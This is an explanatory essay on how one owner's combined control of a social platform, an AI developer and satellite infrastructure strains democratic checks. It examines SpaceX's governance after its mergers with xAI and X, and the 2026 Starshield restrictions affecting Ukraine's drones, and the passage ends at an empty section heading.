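# How concentrated private control of platforms, AI and infrastructure affects democratic institutions

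## Democratic checks, combined ownership and breakdown

Democratic checks limit power by letting some people stop, correct or punish its use by others. The main ones are courts, regulators, legislatures, elections and a free press. Most writing about these checks concerns governments, but they also apply to companies as taxpayers, employers, polluters or litigants. The traditional worry about companies was that one might grow too large in its own market.

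Since about 2022, combined ownership has drawn attention. It means that one person or family controls several of the following: a social network where voters and politicians argue, a developer of artificial intelligence (AI), large stores of personal data, and satellites or data centres that governments need. Elon Musk is the fullest example. He has a single controlling vote over the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, the AI developer xAI and the social network X, meaning he has enough votes to choose the board, whatever share of the capital he owns. Political thinkers disagree about how such holdings affect democratic checks. One tradition treats large companies as a power beyond voters' control, while another treats private fortunes as a restraint on governments.

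### What the checks can do to an owner

A check on power works only if the body exercising it has information about what the powerful are doing and some way to penalize them for it. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, an article about the United Nations Security Council, gives these two conditions. The body must also be independent, because a judge who owes his post to the defendant may have every document and legal power he needs and still not use them. A body is captured when it has lost its independence and serves the interest it ought to restrain.

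Courts have the strongest remedies. A judge can order a company to pay, hand over documents, take down a post or stop a practice. But a court can act only when someone brings a case, and its order has little effect unless officials carry it out and the company has money, staff or customers within the court's reach. Judges must also be able to rule against the powerful without losing their jobs. Bermeo (2016) reports in *On Democratic Backsliding* that a 2014 law in Turkey let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and that more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts within six months.

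Regulators can inspect, license, fine and block mergers without waiting for a lawsuit. To do so they need engineers and accountants who understand the business, access to its records, and budgets that neither the industry nor a minister friendly to it can cut. Legislatures can rewrite the rules for every company at once, summon owners to testify and withhold public money. But laws take years, and a badly targeted one fails to restrain anyone. *Tech Oligarchy Imperils Democratic Information Flows* (Hancock, 2025) makes roughly that complaint about Britain's Online Safety Act. The Act's main provision on false information punishes people who knowingly send it with intent to harm, which prosecutors will struggle to prove, and the Act barely addresses how platforms and their owners help spread it.

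Voters cannot dismiss the owner of a private company. Elections affect private power only through the officials who award contracts, appoint regulators and propose laws, and only where votes are counted honestly, the opposition has a real chance and voters can find out what has been going on. For that information, voters rely largely on the press, which also informs the other checks on power, although it can't give orders and can punish only by exposure. The press needs income and owners who can risk angering the government. An owner's other business interests can have the same effect as censorship. Turkish outlets often belong to holding companies that depend on government contracts, Bermeo writes, and more than eighty journalists lost their jobs during the 2013 Gezi Park protests alone.

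### Four layers, and the difference between owning one and owning several

Private firms own nearly all of the masts, cables, satellites and data centres that carry a phone message. Hancock uses the engineers' term "tech stack" for this arrangement, in which each service depends on those below it. Four layers matter here. A platform is a service where people publish and find content, such as X or Facebook, and its owner decides who may post and what the feed shows first. The AI layer consists of models that write, answer questions and increasingly act on people's behalf, and its owner decides what they will and will not produce. Data means the records of people and organisations that an owner holds or can access. Infrastructure is the underlying equipment, including satellites, rockets, cables, data centres and the computing capacity that companies rent out as cloud services, and its owner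 can grant, ration or withdraw access to it.

A town's only broadband company has a monopoly within one layer. Residents pay too much and wait too long for repairs, but the remedies are familiar. A regulator can cap the price, or a rival can lay a cable. A different problem arises when someone relies on one company for phone software, e-mail, photo storage, documents and an AI assistant. Each product has competitors, so the company may not have a monopoly in any of them, but if a dispute over one product leads to a suspended account, all the others are at risk. On the scale of a state, this becomes leverage across layers, the use of control over one layer, such as satellites, to gain an advantage in a dispute about another, such as a platform.

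An investigation that examines market shares one market at a time can miss dependencies between markets. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues for examining the whole network of dependencies, since several AI models that look like rivals may run on the same supplier's cloud. He considers the danger greatest where four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can obtain an effective review of them. The article is a narrative review of rights in the European Union and does not measure any of this, so the conditions are a checklist rather than a finding. One merit of the checklist is that it does not include size alone as a condition.

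### Older accounts of business power

The best-known modern statement of the old worry that business escapes democratic control is *Politics and Markets* (1977), by the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets out its argument. Lindblom observed that customers can refuse a product, but managers choose where to build, which technology to use and how to organise the work, and these choices shape a whole economy. If they lead to unemployment or a slump, the government can fall. Yet in a market economy a government cannot order a firm to invest. It can only offer inducements such as subsidies, roads, tax breaks and convenient laws. An official who understands this will defer to business and, in Lindblom's words, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so". Lindblom called this the privileged position of business, and concluded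 that the large private corporation does not fit into democratic theory.

Blokland uses the example of the car factory that Musk's company Tesla built in Brandenburg, a German state with about two and a half million people and an economy of some €74 billion. Tesla invested around €5 billion and planned for 12,000 workers at the start. The state's economy minister photographed the site from an aeroplane, posted the pictures, and told an interviewer that Musk had promised to respect German labour law, though a reader wondered why such a promise was needed.

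The same factory shows the limits of the theory. Tesla planned to begin production there in July 2021, but the plant opened in March 2022. At the start of that year it still had no final building permit, while environmental tests and citizens' appeals ran their course. Lindblom claimed only that business gets a great deal and that the economy suffers when it does not get enough, not that business always wins. Pluralists, the school in which he had made his name, thought even this too strong. According to an essay in The Public Interest, they see business as one interest group among many, whose power rises and falls with public opinion, the state of the economy and the skill of its opponents. The dispute is hard to settle because officials who drop a proposal rarely record whether they expected a company to object or simply thought the proposal was bad.

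Direct influence is easier to observe, because donations and meetings can leave records that a journalist or a court may later obtain. Lindblom listed three advantages that companies have in ordinary politics. They have money for parties, campaigns and lobbying. They already have an organisation with paid professionals, while citizens have to build one in their spare time. They also have easy access to officials, who are talking to them anyway. A platform owner can also address the public without buying space, an advantage Lindblom did not have to consider.

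People unhappy with an organisation can leave it or stay and complain, which Hirschman (1978) calls exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and the State*. Owners of capital can do both, and the threat that they will leave makes their complaints more influential. When a government plans to tax the rich or redistribute income, they can move their money abroad or signal that they might, which makes reform costlier even if it goes through. Hirschman thought this was less effective against the largest states, because owners there have nowhere better to move their money. He expected them to try to influence public opinion and policy instead.

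A company's threat to leave is more serious when it supplies infrastructure. A manufacturer that leaves takes future jobs with it, though another may come, whereas a supplier of satellite links that leaves may disable a working function of the state the same day. A government is dependent when it cannot replace a supplier quickly without losing a function it needs. In Hirschman's terms, the supplier can exit and the customer cannot. Dependence allows hold-up, in which the supplier extracts concessions by threatening to withdraw a service the government has come to rely on. Ownership alone creates neither dependence nor hold-up, because a government with a second supplier under contract can switch.

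### Private wealth as a limit on government

There is a respectable case that private capital protects political freedom rather than threatening it. Hirschman quotes eighteenth-century writers who welcomed the exit of capital. Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a paper claim to money that a merchant could send abroad unseen, because rulers who could no longer seize wealth at will had to govern more wisely than they intended. Adam Smith observed that the owner of movable capital would leave a country whose tax inspectors harassed him. Milton Friedman made a related argument in the twentieth century. In the passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, he calls competitive capitalism a necessary but not sufficient condition of political freedom because of its effect on the concentration of power. An unpopular speaker needs a hall, a studio or a website, and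 where many people own such things, "There's always someone else to appeal to," as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) puts it.

That is an argument for many owners. It supports combined ownership only so far as rivals remain in each layer, and it does little for a speaker when one person owns the hall, the studio and the website. Part of the argument still holds, because an owner rich enough to defy a government can shelter critics whom the government would like to silence. A law that weakens such an owner may be the real attack on democracy. Bermeo describes how Ecuador, under president Rafael Correa, barred banks and their shareholders from owning media outlets. The ban looks less like a sensible rule against combined ownership given that Correa's government also made journalists legally liable for information not deemed "true, verified, opportune [and] contextualized".

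### From strain to breakdown

A check is under strain when it still binds but works more slowly, at greater expense or less completely than before. A regulator that wins its case after five years of litigation is under strain, as is a court whose order a company defies for a month before obeying. A check has broken down when it no longer binds and ordinary lawful means, such as an appeal, a new statute or the next election, cannot restore it. Backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by people who hold office or power within them, lies between strain and breakdown.

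Bermeo's definition of backsliding is the standard one. It begins with the words "state-led", and she had presidents, monarchs and soldiers in mind. Her central finding was that open coups and election-day fraud had declined while a slower method, which she called executive aggrandizement, had spread. Elected leaders weaken the checks on themselves one at a time, by referendum or ordinary legislation, so each step has a democratic mandate. Resistance tends to be fragmented because no single change to a judicial council or an electoral boundary sets off mass protests. On this definition, a private owner who holds no office cannot carry out backsliding himself. He can put pressure on a check from outside or help officials weaken it from within, and the difference matters in any given case.

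For the system as a whole there is a blunter test. Democracy, in the formula that the podcast In Pursuit of Development takes from the political scientist Adam Przeworski, is "a system in which incumbents lose elections and leave when they do". The puzzle is why they leave. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), answers with a small model in which a coin toss stands in for the election. The winner takes a share x of whatever government has to distribute, more than half, and the loser gets 1 − x. The incumbent wins the next toss with probability e. For the loser, accepting the result is worth

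D_L = (1 − x) + V_L,

where V_L is the present value of all the later rounds. If that exceeds R_L, the expected value of a violent fight, the loser complies. The winner makes the matching comparison, and holds the next election if x + V_W exceeds R_W. Peace rests on each side's expectation of a turn.

An example with invented numbers shows how the bargain can fail. The winner takes 70 per cent of what is at stake in each round, and both sides value each round at 90 per cent of the one before. If the total at stake in one round counts as 1, a fight is worth 4 to the loser. Compliance is worth 4.8 at even odds and 4.3 if incumbents win nine times in ten, so losers comply in both cases. If incumbents win nineteen times in twenty, it is worth 3.9, and losers do better by fighting. The incumbents' advantage can therefore grow for a long time without visibly changing anyone's conduct, until a small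 further increase makes fighting the better choice for losers. A private owner could affect this calculation without holding office, by raising e (the incumbent's chance of winning) through control of what voters see, or by raising x (the winner's share) if the winner's favour is worth a great deal in contracts.

The historical record is more encouraging than the arithmetic. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) draws on about 3,000 elections since 1788 and reports that a first peaceful handover of power is rare, but that once one has occurred, later ones become much more likely. Przeworski found in 1999 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. In a 2026 interview with Gultasli, *Professor Przeworski*, he named only one exception, Thailand. He denied that democracy faces a worldwide crisis, pointing out that governments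 that had eroded it lost elections in Poland and Hungary. But he also called democracy in the United States "truly in danger", although the country is far above his income threshold. That threshold is based on past cases, and hardly any of them involved private owners like today's.

Some declines do not reverse. Beyond a threshold level of pressure, decline feeds on itself and continues even when the pressure eases. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes how this could happen in Przeworski's framework: if one party tries to overturn a result, its opponents conclude that they may never win again while it holds power and become less willing to follow the rules themselves, which confirms the first party's suspicions. Venezuela shows the risk of judging the outcome too early. At the end of 2015, Bermeo saw the opposition's victory in that year's legislative election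 as a sign that voters could still regain power. In 2026, Przeworski named Venezuela and Turkey as countries where incumbents had entrenched themselves and resistance may have come too late. Researchers look for statistical signs that a threshold is near, but a well-informed observer could not see Venezuela's in 2015.

Przeworski's test also detects democratic decline late. A governing party may still be able to lose an election when the courts no longer bind anyone and its friends own the press, so each check needs to be examined separately. An analysis of any dispute between a government and an owner should therefore establish which check came under pressure, which layer the pressure came from, and whether the check held.

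## SpaceX, xAI and X under one controlling vote

Elon Musk brought a platform, an AI developer and a satellite network into one company in ten months. On 28 March 2025 xAI, which he started in 2023, bought X. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, and X with it. The deal valued the combined company at $1.3 trillion, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June 2026, and the offering raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

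An American company that sells shares to the public must first publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Much of the detail about the combined company comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 3 June. The document is also meant to sell shares, so its figures deserve more trust than its promotional language.

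Musk controlled all three companies before the mergers, so SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI and X. The mergers changed who owned the assets more than who controlled them. The combined company can now move money, data and equipment internally, without a contract between firms that have different minority shareholders.

### Ten votes against one

SpaceX has two classes of voting share. A Class A share, the kind the public can buy, has one vote, and a Class B share has ten. Imagine a company with 60 Class A shares and 40 Class B shares, whose founder owns 24 of the Class B shares and nothing else. There are 60 + 400 = 460 votes, and the founder has 240 of them. He owns 24 per cent of the shares and has 52 per cent of the votes.

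Musk's position is stronger than that. On the share counts in SpaceX's prospectus, he would have 0.849 billion Class A and 5.219 billion Class B shares after the offering, about 46 per cent of all shares. His part of the vote would be

(0.849 + 10 × 5.219) / (7.380 + 10 × 5.696) = 53.04 / 64.34 = 82.4 per cent.

The banks handling the sale then used an option to sell more Class A shares, which lowered the figure to 82.3 per cent. About 1.3 billion of his Class B shares are a performance award he has not yet earned. A billion of them vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. He can vote them now, and they supply about a fifth of all the votes in the company.

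Takeovers paid for in Class A shares hardly dilute Musk's control. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, for $60 billion in such shares. At the offering price of $135, SpaceX would issue 444 million new shares, and Musk would lose about half a percentage point of the vote.

Class B holders also have a separate right to elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of nine. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists, and only they can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, but it can keep its ten votes if it passes to a family member or a family trust. Other people own roughly 477 million Class B shares, so Musk needs to keep only slightly more than that to hold a majority of the class. He could therefore sell down to less than 4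 per cent of the company and still choose most of the board.

### What shareholders can still do

Nasdaq, the stock exchange where SpaceX is listed, treats a company as "controlled" if one holder has more than half the votes for directors. It excuses such companies from having a majority of independent directors and from having independent committees to set pay and nominate directors. SpaceX told investors that it would use some of these exemptions. It must still have an audit committee of only independent directors, which is to review most dealings above $120,000 with directors, executives and large shareholders. This rule can cover contracts with Tesla, but not a transfer from the Starlink budget to the AI budget, because that money stays within SpaceX.

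The company's bylaws restrict which shareholders can sue the directors on its behalf (a derivative suit) or put proposals to a shareholder meeting. To sue, a shareholder must hold at least 3 per cent of the shares, alone or with others, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Most proposals also require a 3 per cent stake, held for six months, and the proposer must solicit the holders of 67 per cent of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 per cent of the votes, so any other proposer has to solicit him.

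Shareholders who do sue must go to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if another court refuses to transfer the case there. They give up jury trials and cannot combine their claims in a class action unless the company agrees. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith, and a claimant must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, and Texas enacted the ownership thresholds in 2025.

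Some of these provisions may not survive a legal challenge. Federal law reserves certain securities claims for federal courts, and SpaceX concedes that its position on that point is untested. However, a federal judge has enforced a similar 3 per cent threshold at another Texas company. The bylaws also apply only to disputes between shareholders and the company or its managers, so they do not bind regulators, prosecutors, customers or foreign courts.

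The fullest objections come from the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from an association of American pension funds and other large investors with about $5.2 trillion in assets. The Council asked for one vote per share or, failing that, for the unequal votes to expire after seven years unless each class voted to extend them. It wanted at least two-thirds of the directors to be independent, and it opposed the arbitration rules and a charter that leaves Musk free to run competing businesses. It objected to letting insiders sell shares in stages within months of the offering, because buyers can sue over false statements in a prospectus only if they can trace their shares to that offering, which becomes practically impossible once older shares are mixed in. The Council sent its letter on 9 June, three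 days before trading began.

Even so, the Council of Institutional Investors accepts that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value". Founder control is attractive for a company like SpaceX because shareholders looking for quick returns might have stopped projects such as Starship. SpaceX spent $3 billion on Starship research and development in 2025, when the rocket had yet to deliver a payload, and the company's accumulated losses had reached $41 billion by March 2026. Those who bought shares in June could also read the terms beforehand.

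Users of X and governments that rely on Starlink did not agree to such terms, but giving shareholders more votes would not necessarily help them. A board answerable to pension funds might give in to a government sooner, because a long dispute costs money. Musk can hold out, which helps users when a government is trying to censor them but harms them when the law is reasonable. He can also start disputes that a more cautious board would avoid.

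### The size of each layer

SpaceX reports its business in three segments. Space sells launches, Connectivity is mostly the satellite internet network Starlink, and AI consists of data centres, the Grok models and X. SpaceX gives these results for 2025, in billions of dollars:

| Segment | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
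| AI, including X | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
| Whole company | 18.7 | −2.6 | 20.7 |

The company's position is strongest in infrastructure. SpaceX reports that it has launched more than 80 per cent of the mass sent into orbit worldwide each year since 2023, including its own satellites. In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the US national security launch programme and all five American crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station. At the end of March 2026 it had about 9,600 Starlink satellites, roughly three-quarters of all active manoeuvrable satellites. They served 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries, territories and other markets, a number that rose to 12 million by the end of June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). US federal agencies supplied about a fifth of the company's revenue in 2025, or some $3.7 billion.

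Musk has a dominant position in rocket launches and satellite internet, but his platform and AI businesses, though large, face strong competitors. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, of whom 117 million used Grok's AI features. SpaceX acknowledges intense competition for advertisers, users and AI customers.

### What moves between the layers

Starlink's profit helps pay for AI, but it covers less of the cost than people often suppose. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* describes Starlink as the cash machine that funds everything else. In 2025, the Connectivity segment's operating profit was about a third of what the AI segment spent on buildings and equipment. In the second quarter of 2026, it was about a tenth, based on SiliconANGLE's figures of $1.66 billion in profit and $15.83 billion in AI capital spending. Lenders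 and investors supplied much of the rest. Starlink's steady income probably made them more willing to provide the money, but that is hard to measure from the accounts.

*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue overtook Connectivity revenue in the third quarter of 2026, reaching $7.56 billion against $5.25 billion. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which Connectivity earned $2.37 billion. That leaves about $0.4 billion for Space and AI together, so the AI segment may no longer need Starlink to cover its running costs. Capital spending for the whole company was still $19.6 billion that quarter.

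X supplies Grok with data and makes Grok available to its users. SpaceX calls X a "data engine" for its AI and counts about 350 million daily posts, including exchanges with Grok and posts written by AI. Grok can draw on these posts as they appear. Other AI developers would have to buy such access, and Musk's company decides whether to sell it. SpaceX warns that a fall in the number or quality of posts on X could slow the development of its AI.

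SpaceX hopes to start placing AI data centres in orbit as early as 2028, which would take thousands of launches a year at the scale it has in mind. It has told investors that it may give its own payloads priority over additional US government contracts and other customers to reach that goal. A government agency that needs a satellite launched could then have to wait behind SpaceX's own AI payloads.

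In May 2026 SpaceX leased part of its computing capacity to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. The lease covers about 325,000 Nvidia processors at two data-centre complexes in and around Memphis. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced rate for the first two months. A full year's rent is $15 billion, about four-fifths of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. The Next Web reports that one unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, already accounted for 19.5 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

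Marciniak's concern that rival AI models may depend on the same supplier applies here. After the first three months, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end the lease on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX tells investors that it can reallocate the capacity to its own projects if needed. Ninety days is very little time to replace so many processors. SpaceX took 91 days to bring the first part of its second complex into service, which it presents as exceptionally fast, and it puts the industry norm for a much smaller data centre on an empty site at about two years. Anthropic could rent elsewhere only if other suppliers had enough spare capacity. But SpaceX would lose its largest known AI customer, so ending the lease would be expensive. The deal also counts against the simplest fear about combined ownership, that an owner will always deny capacity to rivals, because in this case the owner chose to rent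 it to one.

### Advantages and weak points

Combined ownership lets Musk decide who gets access to posts, processors and launches first, what rivals pay, and whether rivals get access at all. A separate AI company could buy these services but would not control those decisions. Musk can also coordinate decisions across the businesses. For instance, he could offer a government better satellite service while its regulator is investigating X. Nothing in the prospectus shows that he has done so, though an investor document would be unlikely to disclose it. The filings establish only that he has the means to use one business as leverage for another.

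The same connections give courts and regulators more leverage. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's financial assets in the country over alleged violations of Brazilian law by X. SpaceX objects that it did not own X at the time and that only Musk linked the two companies. That objection is weaker now that SpaceX owns X. A satellite operator has paying customers, bank accounts and a radio licence it needs to keep, while a social network can operate in a country with almost no property there.

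Regulators could gain in two further ways. First, some laws set fines as a percentage of worldwide revenue, and X now belongs to a group that took in $14.6 billion in a single quarter, according to Gerut. X could therefore face much larger fines if regulators may count the whole group's revenue. Second, a single ruling on data could restrict both the platform's business and the training of the company's AI models. In February 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises the AI segment's handling of personal data in Europe, opened an inquiry into Grok's use of Europeans' data on X that could lead to such a ruling.

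The United States government has the most influence over SpaceX, and depends on it the most. It licenses the company's rockets and radio spectrum, and it can cancel contracts at its own convenience. SpaceX warns investors that its contracts and its treatment by regulators may depend on which party controls the presidency and Congress. In the terms of Przeworski's model, the election winner's favour is worth a great deal to SpaceX, so its owner has a financial reason to care who wins. Other governments may hesitate to buy a service that could be suspended for political reasons, especially after the restrictions on Starlink in Ukraine. In a dispute between SpaceX and Washington, the side that could replace the other sooner would have more bargaining power. If Washington cancelled all its contracts, SpaceX would lose business that made up about a fifth of its 2025 revenue, and the government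 would lose the rockets that carried nearly all of its larger national security missions that year.

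## Who can switch off Ukraine's satellite links

Ukraine depends on SpaceX but has far less bargaining power than Washington. Ukrainian drones use a military satellite service that the American government buys from SpaceX, and Ukraine is not a party to the contract. In October 2026 that service began cutting out on fast-moving Ukrainian drones. Almost eight weeks later, members of Congress were still asking who had made the decision.

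### Starlink and the two meanings of Starshield

The terms of use for Starlink, SpaceX's commercial service, forbid offensive military operations. Starshield, the version for governments, covers two arrangements. Banco and Slattery (2026) report in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* that the Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, including a constellation for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The US government also buys a communications service called Starshield that runs on SpaceX's commercial satellites. Ukraine's drones use this service.

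The two meanings matter because Musk wrote on X on 14 October that Starshield systems are "owned and controlled by the US government", and that any limits are therefore up to the military and ultimately the president. That fits the satellites the Pentagon owns, but it probably doesn't describe the service in Ukraine. James Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made this distinction in a letter to Musk on 20 November (Himes, 2026). He acknowledged that the service uses the Starlink satellites but denied that this entitles SpaceX to change it unilaterally.

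SpaceX operates the network, so even if the president ordered a restriction, the company's staff would probably have to impose it. The contract should show whether the company may also restrict service without such an order, and how much notice it must give. According to a letter on the website of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), SpaceX had not explained by mid-November how far it may impose or lift limits on its own authority.

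### How the limits work

The October restriction limited the speed at which a terminal could travel and stay connected, not its data speed, as EconoTimes' *Musk Ordered Starlink Movement Limit Affecting Ukraine Drones, WSJ Reports* (2026) points out. A drone could still fly faster than the limit of about 160 kilometres an hour, but its terminal lost its connection and its pilot could no longer steer it by satellite.

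A geographic limit blocks terminals outside an approved area. SpaceX can enforce one because the network has to know roughly where a terminal is to serve it. If the approved area ends near the front line, troops who advance can lose their links.

Both methods are crude. An interceptor defending a city from an attack drone may have the same speed and position as a strike drone heading for a Russian fuel depot. SpaceX could in principle exempt the terminals on interceptors, but Ukraine would have to supply a list of them and keep it up to date.

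### From Crimea to the 2026 restrictions

Musk was already making such decisions in autumn 2022. He refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. He also ordered a blackout in regions such as Kherson and Donetsk, saying he feared Russian escalation, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026). Reuters reported in July 2025 that he gave the order while Ukraine was retaking territory. The refusal is easier to defend than the blackout, which cut off a working service that troops in Kherson had come to rely on. A congressional aide told the Associated Press that concern about Musk's control of Starlink was one reason for creating Starshield.

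The Starshield restrictions began without warning on the night of 13 October 2026. Terminals on fast-moving platforms lost their connection and several missions were disrupted, according to *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), a summary on the Ukrainian news site h.ua. By 15 October the terminals worked again, but only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour. On 23 October Trump announced that Musk had lifted the limits, but the US military and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said they were still in force, according to h.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону відмовився розслідувати перебої Starlink і Starshield в Україні* (2026). Zelensky reported normal service the next day.

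On 12 November Zelensky reported new restrictions. SpaceX told the news site Axios, "This is false. There has been no change" (Mollman, 2026, *Elon Musk's influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny*). Zelensky said the company had blamed any connection problems on "some kind of technical issue", an explanation he did not believe.

Both statements could be true if SpaceX had lifted the October limits in only part of the country. It could then deny making any change while Ukrainian units elsewhere were still losing their links. In mid-November, two soldiers told Cook (2026) in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that the October caps were still in place, and Himes understood that SpaceX had restored "some of" the service. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by 2 December Zelensky was complaining about a cap over Russian-occupied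 land. But Zelensky had declared on 24 October that the service was back to normal, so there may have been a second restriction.

### What happened to the interceptors

Ukrainian forces use Starlink mostly for communications and data. Cook reports that they use Starshield to steer interceptor drones into incoming Russian drones and to guide strike drones to targets up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

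Meanwhile, Russia was launching many more jet-powered Shaheds, a faster version of its usual attack drone. Ukraine's prime minister expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 of them in November, twelve times as many as in August. An interceptor that loses contact with its pilot above 160 kilometres an hour cannot catch them. Zelensky blamed the speed cap for successful attacks on electrical substations shortly before winter. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, expected the cap to put much more strain on Ukraine's other air defences, such as fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles.

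The damage caused by the cap is harder to estimate. There appears to be no public count of failed interceptions, and a twelvefold increase in jet-powered drones would have led to more hits even with perfect connections. Democratic senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons wrote that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks during the October restrictions. The article they cited reports 1,600 bombs and 2,300 drones over one week, so the total includes many weapons the interceptors were not meant to stop. Andrii Biletskyi, whose army corps had led an advance near the city of Lyman that summer, said the changes affected military operations only briefly and did more harm to civilians.

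### Conflicting accounts of the order

News organisations with good sources have reached different conclusions. Reuters traced the order to the White House. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk, as does The Wall Street Journal. Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026) summarises the Journal's account and a further one from The Telegraph. The people directly involved have also contradicted one another:

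| Date in 2026 | Who | Account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Musk | The military, and ultimately the president, decide any Starshield limits | Banco and Slattery |
| 15 October | Two US officials and a Western official | The order came from inside the White House | Banco and Slattery |
| 15 October | A senior US official | The president never made such a request | Banco and Slattery |
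| By 16 October | White House | There was a "technical malfunction" | h.ua |
| 16 October | Trump | He gave no order and did not know who might have | Meduza |
| 16 October | Sources of The Telegraph | Musk proposed the limits to Trump, who agreed, according to one of them | Meduza |
| 20 October | Sources of The Wall Street Journal | Musk ordered the limits, but sources differ on whether he spoke to Trump first | Meduza |
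| 20 October | Sources of CBS News | Musk's decision led to the limits | CBS News |
| About 20 October | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | The Pentagon issued no directive | EconoTimes |
| October | Secretary of State Marco Rubio | No one at the White House gave an order | Mollman |
| 24–25 October | Musk | SpaceX restricted Starlink over a breach of terms, but the government controls Starshield | Associated Press |
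| 12 November | SpaceX | It has not imposed new limits | Mollman |

Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service, and Rubio said that Starlink access was up to the company. But Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk.

Some of these accounts are compatible. Musk could have proposed the limits, someone in the White House could have agreed, and the Pentagon could have received the message that Reuters' sources describe. The senior official's denial covers only Trump personally, and the Pentagon could have received a message without issuing a directive. But Rubio's denial contradicts Reuters. A senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Kyiv had phoned the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon and learned that the White House had made the decision. That supports the Reuters account, but the Ukrainians were relying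 on what American officials told them.

Statements made after the first few days are less reliable. As the uproar grew, SpaceX contacted the White House to agree on a statement that the two had coordinated their actions, according to the Journal's sources. Vance's hint may therefore reflect the agreed explanation rather than what happened beforehand. Network logs and messages from before 14 October would be much better evidence.

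The possible motives do not settle the matter either. Washington wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, which Trump blamed for high fuel prices before the midterm elections, and American officials had threatened to withhold intelligence about Russian missile launches. A White House order would fit that campaign. Musk had his own motive if he believed that Ukraine was breaking SpaceX's rules. In none of these accounts did SpaceX demand a concession for restoring the service, so the episode shows Ukraine's dependence on its supplier but not a hold-up.

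Members of Congress from Silicon Valley argued in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) that either a private contractor had made life-and-death security decisions on its own or Trump had restricted an ally's military communications. They left out the possibility that Musk and officials decided together. Each could then blame the other, and Congress would find it harder to hold either responsible.

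### SpaceX's right to set terms

Musk accuses Ukraine of using commercial Starlink terminals for offensive drone strikes, contrary to the terms of service. Ukrainian officials deny it. If he is right, SpaceX has a reasonable case for restricting those terminals. Companies normally decide what customers may do with their products. A satellite operator has unusually strong reasons to do so, because a link that guides a drone to its target involves the company in the attack and could give Russia a reason to attack its satellites. Musk may have overestimated the danger of escalation in 2022, but a private company has no general duty to take part in every operation a customer plans.

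Ukraine has also gained a great deal from SpaceX. Himes, one of the company's sharpest critics, called the Starshield service "invaluable". Ukrainian pilots could steer interceptors by satellite only because SpaceX had built a network that worked over a battlefield. A supplier that faces congressional inquiries and threats to its contracts for enforcing its terms may be slower to help the next country at war.

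This defence is much weaker for Starshield, which SpaceX sells to governments for national-security work. A breach of the Starlink terms could justify switching off the commercial terminals involved, but would not by itself justify a cap on interceptors using a different service. Musk denies having restricted Starshield at all, so he does not claim that it would. Hegseth's remark implies that SpaceX may have a contractual right to restrict Starshield, but Himes says it does not. SpaceX could have warned Ukraine of even a lawful restriction, which would have let Ukraine reroute missions or move other air defences into place.

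### What Congress has learned

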